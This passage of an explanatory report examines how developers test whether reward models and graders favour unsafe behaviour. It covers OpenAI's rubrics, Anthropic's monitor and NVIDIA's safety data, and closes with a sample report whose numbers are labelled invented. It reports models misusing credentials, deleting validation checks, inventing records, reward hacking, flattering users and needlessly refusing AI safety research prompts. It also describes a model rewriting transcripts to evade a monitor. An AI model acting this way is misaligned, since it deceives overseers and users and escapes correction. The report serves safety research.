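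OpenAI's published methods have the same focus. *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches: fixed tests for known failures, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that search for new failures. The fixed tests, which the GPT-6.2 system cards cover, check whether models mislead users, exceed their permissions or get round explicit restrictions, among other things. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. None of the three approaches tests how a reward model scores such conduct.

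OpenAI also compared its fixed tests with real use. Models that often engaged in "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about what a test is for) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, because one might expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models even though they gave inaccurate estimates of how often models would misbehave.

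### Monitoring transcripts during training

A team can use transcripts from training to see what the policy is learning while the reward is still changing it. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour at each stage of reinforcement learning, and uses the results to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. Its account of how it measures alignment doesn't include the rates.

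Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers its April 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, includes a test of the monitor. Anthropic ran the monitor on a varied set of reward hacks, which are ways of earning a high reward without doing the task as intended. The monitor detected about 90% of them often enough that the team would have treated each as a severe issue if it had appeared in training. It also reliably detected every dataset in the test that Anthropic already knew could make models misbehave more broadly.

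The 90% is a share of the hacks Anthropic chose to test, so it doesn't show how many unfamiliar ones the monitor would catch. One hack that the monitor did not reliably flag is especially relevant to reward models. The policy stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it. Fein and colleagues found a similar weakness in the open reward models they tested, all of which preferred the more confident of two wrong answers.

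Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts so that the monitor would be less likely to notice the hacks. With a single attempt, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. When the model had up to ten rounds and could see the monitor's reasoning between them, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically hard for the monitor, because its models aren't trained against the monitor and so get no practice at evading it.

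A monitor can only detect behavior that appears in the transcripts. If the policy refuses a harmful request every time during training, the monitor has nothing to flag, even if the reward model would have scored compliance higher than refusal.

A team may also see a warning in the transcripts and misjudge its importance. During the training of Mythos Preview, the monitor found reward hacking that loosely resembled the model's later misconduct, but Anthropic couldn't tell how it would carry over to real use. Anthropic writes that it was "not aware of the level of risk that the model posed" when it first deployed the model internally. It regards the misconduct mainly as accidental misgeneralisation, which it wouldn't expect to see directly in training data.

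### Checking environments and graders

Before training, Anthropic checks its environments for possible reward hacks and for cases where the grader rewards something other than what the prompt asks for. The team found and fixed many problems, but it hasn't measured how many the process catches, and it knows that some got through. It also checked separately for environments that might reward a model for gaining power or influence. No environment scored highly, and a manual review of the highest-scoring ones found nothing concerning.

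These checks are the closest thing in Anthropic's account of training to a safety test of a reward signal. Like a two-sided test of a reward model, they check whether a grader could reward the wrong behaviour. But an environment check usually covers one kind of task, whereas a general reward model must score answers to almost any request.

Anthropic also found that an error let the code that assigned rewards read the model's private reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. That code sometimes included preference models, Anthropic's term for reward models. The error affected computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. It also occurred in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the reward depends on the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the reasoning less useful for detecting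 misconduct. Anthropic doesn't know how much this happened.

OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake in the training of some of its recent models. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, examined the disclosure in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Two leading developers have therefore found that their graders had access to information they were supposed to ignore, which is a good reason to check a grader's inputs as well as its preferences.

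OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published in late September 2026, address the same problem. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders, cleaning training datasets with a combination of AI agents and manual review, and tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. These recommendations don't show how often OpenAI's own graders reward unsafe behaviour.

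Anthropic noticed that a model was refusing too many requests about AI safety research. It found that an imbalance between existing safety datasets was causing needless refusals of prompts with certain stylistic features, and it showed that those features affected refusal rates. It corrected the imbalance without adding training data on AI safety research. The policy had learned to respond to wording instead of harm, which is the same fault that wording controls are designed to detect in a reward model.

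### OpenAI's readable rubrics

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, describes one method for examining what a reward model prefers. The researchers translated reward models into rubrics, which are written grading instructions that a person can read. They started with a reward model and a collection of prompts with two answers each, then looked for a rubric that would lead an ordinary language model, acting as judge, to prefer the same answers as the reward model.

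The method, called ARGO, repeats four steps.

1. A language model writes many candidate rubrics.
2. A judge uses each rubric to compare pairs of answers, and the rubric earns a score for how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the rubric writer more likely to produce high-scoring rubrics.
4. The system reviews the latest attempts and adds what worked and what didn't to the writer's instructions.

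The score depends on probabilities as well as on which answer wins. For each pair, ARGO tries to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q)),

where p is the reward model's probability that the first answer is better and q is the judge's. If p is 0.9, a judge with q = 0.6 picks the same winner but has a divergence of about 0.23. A judge with q = 0.85 has a divergence of about 0.01. ARGO therefore favours a rubric that reproduces the strength of a preference, which is useful for safety because the size of the margin affects how far training moves the policy.

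Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users (Population A) and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better (Population B). The published excerpts from the best rubrics differ in ways that matter for safety.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety category in the excerpt | None | Refuse unsafe requests, avoid enabling harm, protect privacy |
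| Refusals and caution | May penalise over-caution or refusing to guess | Prefers refusals under 60 words without excessive apology |
| User's premise | Tends to accept it | No specific rule |
| Accuracy | Values concrete output "even if minor inaccuracies" | Penalises invented details and false claims of having acted |

Sodhi and colleagues point out that the excerpt for Population A suggests mild sycophancy. A reward model that favours accepting the user's premise could teach a policy to agree with a mistaken user. Population B's preference for short refusals concerns how a refusal reads, not whether the request was harmful.

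The lack of a safety category in the rubrics is only weak evidence that the reward model ignores safety. On Population A, the rubrics reached about 76% agreement on held-out pairs, leaving roughly a quarter of the preferences unexplained. If 2% of the pairs contained a harmful request, a rubric that ranked all of those pairs wrongly would score only 2 points lower than one that ranked them all correctly, so including safety would barely improve ARGO's agreement. The reward model could therefore strongly prefer refusing dangerous requests even though the rubrics omit safety.

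The safety category for Population B doesn't show that the experts cared more about safety either, because, as Sodhi and colleagues note, the two groups saw different prompts and answers as well as having different preferences. If the experts saw more harmful requests, a safety category would have improved agreement more for them even if both reward models treated such requests the same way. Running both reward models on the same matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests would distinguish between the two explanations.

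A rubric's stated weights can also be misleading. One rubric from the middle of training for Population B gave safety a default weight of 5% and task fulfilment 30%, so an answer could make up for losing every safety mark by gaining a sixth of the available marks for task fulfilment. But the rubric used different weights for sensitive topics, and later rubrics, which agreed better with the reward model, mostly dropped explicit weights. The 5% therefore doesn't measure how much safety affects the reward model's scores.

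ARGO can still help a team decide what to test. In a separate experiment on webpages, it showed that a reward model gave more weight to visual layout than to whether a page worked, and the model preferred a page with broken buttons. A safety team that finds a surprising line in a rubric could similarly write pairs of answers that isolate the suspected preference. Sodhi and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how reliably editing a rubric will remove an unwanted preference from the trained policy. They publish no safety accuracy for either reward model and don't say whether OpenAI used either one to train a released product.

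### NVIDIA's safety preference data

NVIDIA describes its safety data in more detail than OpenAI or Anthropic. Its *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) presents an open language model and the reward model that helped train it. NVIDIA trained a large Qwen3 language model to serve as the reward model by comparing two answers. It reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and rates the pair from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

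Its training data combined two collections of general preferences with synthetic safety pairs. NVIDIA built those pairs differently for harmful and safe prompts.

| Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A safe response | An unsafe answer, from a jailbreak template or from asking a model directly |
| Safe | An ordinary answer that passed a safety filter | A needless refusal, from a refusal template |

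This design is better than training only on pairs in which the refusal is right. If the safe responses to harmful prompts are mostly refusals, a refusal phrase predicts the chosen answer on harmful prompts and the rejected answer on safe ones, so the reward model has to use the prompt to tell which applies. HH-RLHF has few pairs that teach this distinction directly, and OpenAI's first batch of safety data for its rule-based reward project had too few examples of bad refusals.

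The reward model could still learn shortcuts from this data. Templates may produce recognisable wording, which the reward model could learn to reject. NVIDIA generated candidates with five open models and picked one chosen and one rejected answer at random, which reduced the risk that the reward model would learn one model's style. But an automatic classifier labelled the answers for safety, so the labels would include its mistakes. If the harmful and safe prompts also differ in topic, the reward model could rely on the topic, as the mixed models trained on HH-RLHF may have done.

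NVIDIA tested the reward model on RM-Bench, JudgeBench (a test for models that judge answers) and an internal validation set, and found that performance rose steadily during training. Its account of the reward model doesn't report RM-Bench accuracy separately for harmful and harmless prompts, or the share of the training data that came from the safety pairs. The separate accuracy figures could have settled much of the question of whether the model encodes safety, and NVIDIA probably already had the results needed to report them. NVIDIA released the reward model publicly, so outside researchers can measure its accuracy on each type of prompt themselves.

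Besides the reward model's score, NVIDIA's reward includes a term that favours short answers. Among 16 answers to the same prompt, the shortest earns 0.5 points more than the longest, and an equal adjustment applies to the length of the reasoning. Helpfulness scores run from 1 to 5, so the difference is noticeable. Like the length penalty in *Rufus-Air*, this term could favour short refusals whatever the reward model prefers. NVIDIA's main results for the finished model cover knowledge, reasoning, agents, chat, long documents and languages, but include no safety test.

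### Reading the gaps

The numbers may be missing for several reasons. Anthropic removed passages on training from the public version of its *Alignment Risk Update* to protect intellectual property, and those passages could include tests of reward models. Frontier training also uses many environments with different graders, so a developer may not have one reward model whose score would summarise the whole run.

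Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI all published some of these tests on their own reward models between 2022 and 2024. They probably still run some, but outsiders can't tell what they now test or what they find.

The numbers matter because tests of the policy can miss a fault in the reward. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic. OpenAI had changed the reward signal, and its pre-release checks did not keep the problem from reaching users. Sodhi and colleagues cite this as an example of what could happen if a team optimised for the preferences they found in Population A. Comparing how the old and new reward signals scored flattering and honest answers might have given an earlier warning, but someone would have had to think of including such answers in the test.

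A flaw in a reward model can also shape a policy's aims more broadly. For an auditing exercise that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers deliberately trained a language model to pursue whatever it believed reward models score highly, including behavior they are known to score highly by mistake. The exercise shows that a model can be trained to have this aim, but not that the aim arises in ordinary training.

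Outside assessors may fill some of the gaps. In November 2026, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on the assessment. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and a missing test of the reward model would be one such gap. None of the announced assignments specifically covers reward models, and the assessors have not yet published their reports.

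### What a sufficient report would contain

OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. That documentation could include a short report on the reward. OpenAI's later post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, also organises safeguards by stage, with sandboxes during research and alignment tests at internal deployment.

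The following example, in which every number is invented, shows what that part might contain. A team uses a learned reward model together with a rule-based reward, and tests both on 1,000 harmful prompts and a harmless counterpart to each.

**Data (invented)**

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety share of preference data | 6,000 of 200,000 pairs, or 3% |
| Balance of the safety pairs | 3,000 where the refusal is right, 3,000 where the answer is right |
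| Prompts used in reinforcement learning | 5% harmful, 5% harmless but similar |

**Preferences (invented)**

| Measure | Reward model alone | Reward model plus rules |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal wins, harmful prompts | 41% | 94% |
| Answer wins, harmless twins | 97% | 95% |
| Compliance margin, harmful prompts | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| Compliance margin, harmless twins | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Harm sensitivity | 1.7 | 3.5 |

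**Wording and internal tests (invented)**

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding a refusal phrase, with harm unchanged | Total reward rises by 0.3 |
| Removing harmful instructions, with wording unchanged | Total reward rises by 1.3 |
| Copying selected activations from the harmful prompt to its harmless twin | Reward model's compliance margin falls from 2.1 to 1.0 |
| Copying the same number of random activations | Margin falls from 2.1 to 2.0 |

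**Policy behaviour (invented)**

| Policy | Complies with harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12% | 6% |
| After training with the reward model alone | 19% | 1% |
| After training with the reward model plus rules | 2% | 2% |

A reader of this report could tell that most of the safety comes from the rules. The reward model responds to harm, with a harm sensitivity of 1.7, but it still scores compliance above refusal on most harmful prompts. The rules lower the compliance margin by 2.0 points on harmful prompts and by only 0.2 on harmless ones, which is enough to correct the ranking without much over-refusal.

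The wording tests show that the total reward depends mostly on harm. The refusal phrase accounts for 0.3 of the 1.6-point margin in favour of refusal, and removing the dangerous content accounts for the other 1.3. The internal test supports this for the reward model itself. Copying the selected activations closes 1.1 points of the 1.7-point gap between harmful and harmless prompts, while copying random ones closes 0.1. To show that this result isn't specific to the prompts it used, the team would need to select the activations on one set of prompts and test them on another.

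The policy results connect the scores to behaviour. Training with the reward model alone made the policy comply with more harmful requests, which is a clear warning to anyone who might reuse that model without the rules. The middle row requires a second training run, which would be expensive for a frontier model, but a developer could run the comparison on a smaller policy and report that it used one. Repeating the comparison would also help, because Peng and colleagues' results were so erratic.

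The preference test takes less work, especially for a team that already has the prompts. With 1,000 harmful prompts, the sampling error on the 41% is about 3 percentage points either way, small enough to show that the reward model alone usually prefers compliance.

This example covers only refusals, so a full report would need similar rows for other kinds of safety. To test for sycophancy, the team could score an answer that corrects a user's false claim against one that agrees with it. To test whether an agent stays within its authorised scope, the team could score two answers that complete the same task, one using credentials the user supplied and the other using credentials the agent found on the machine.
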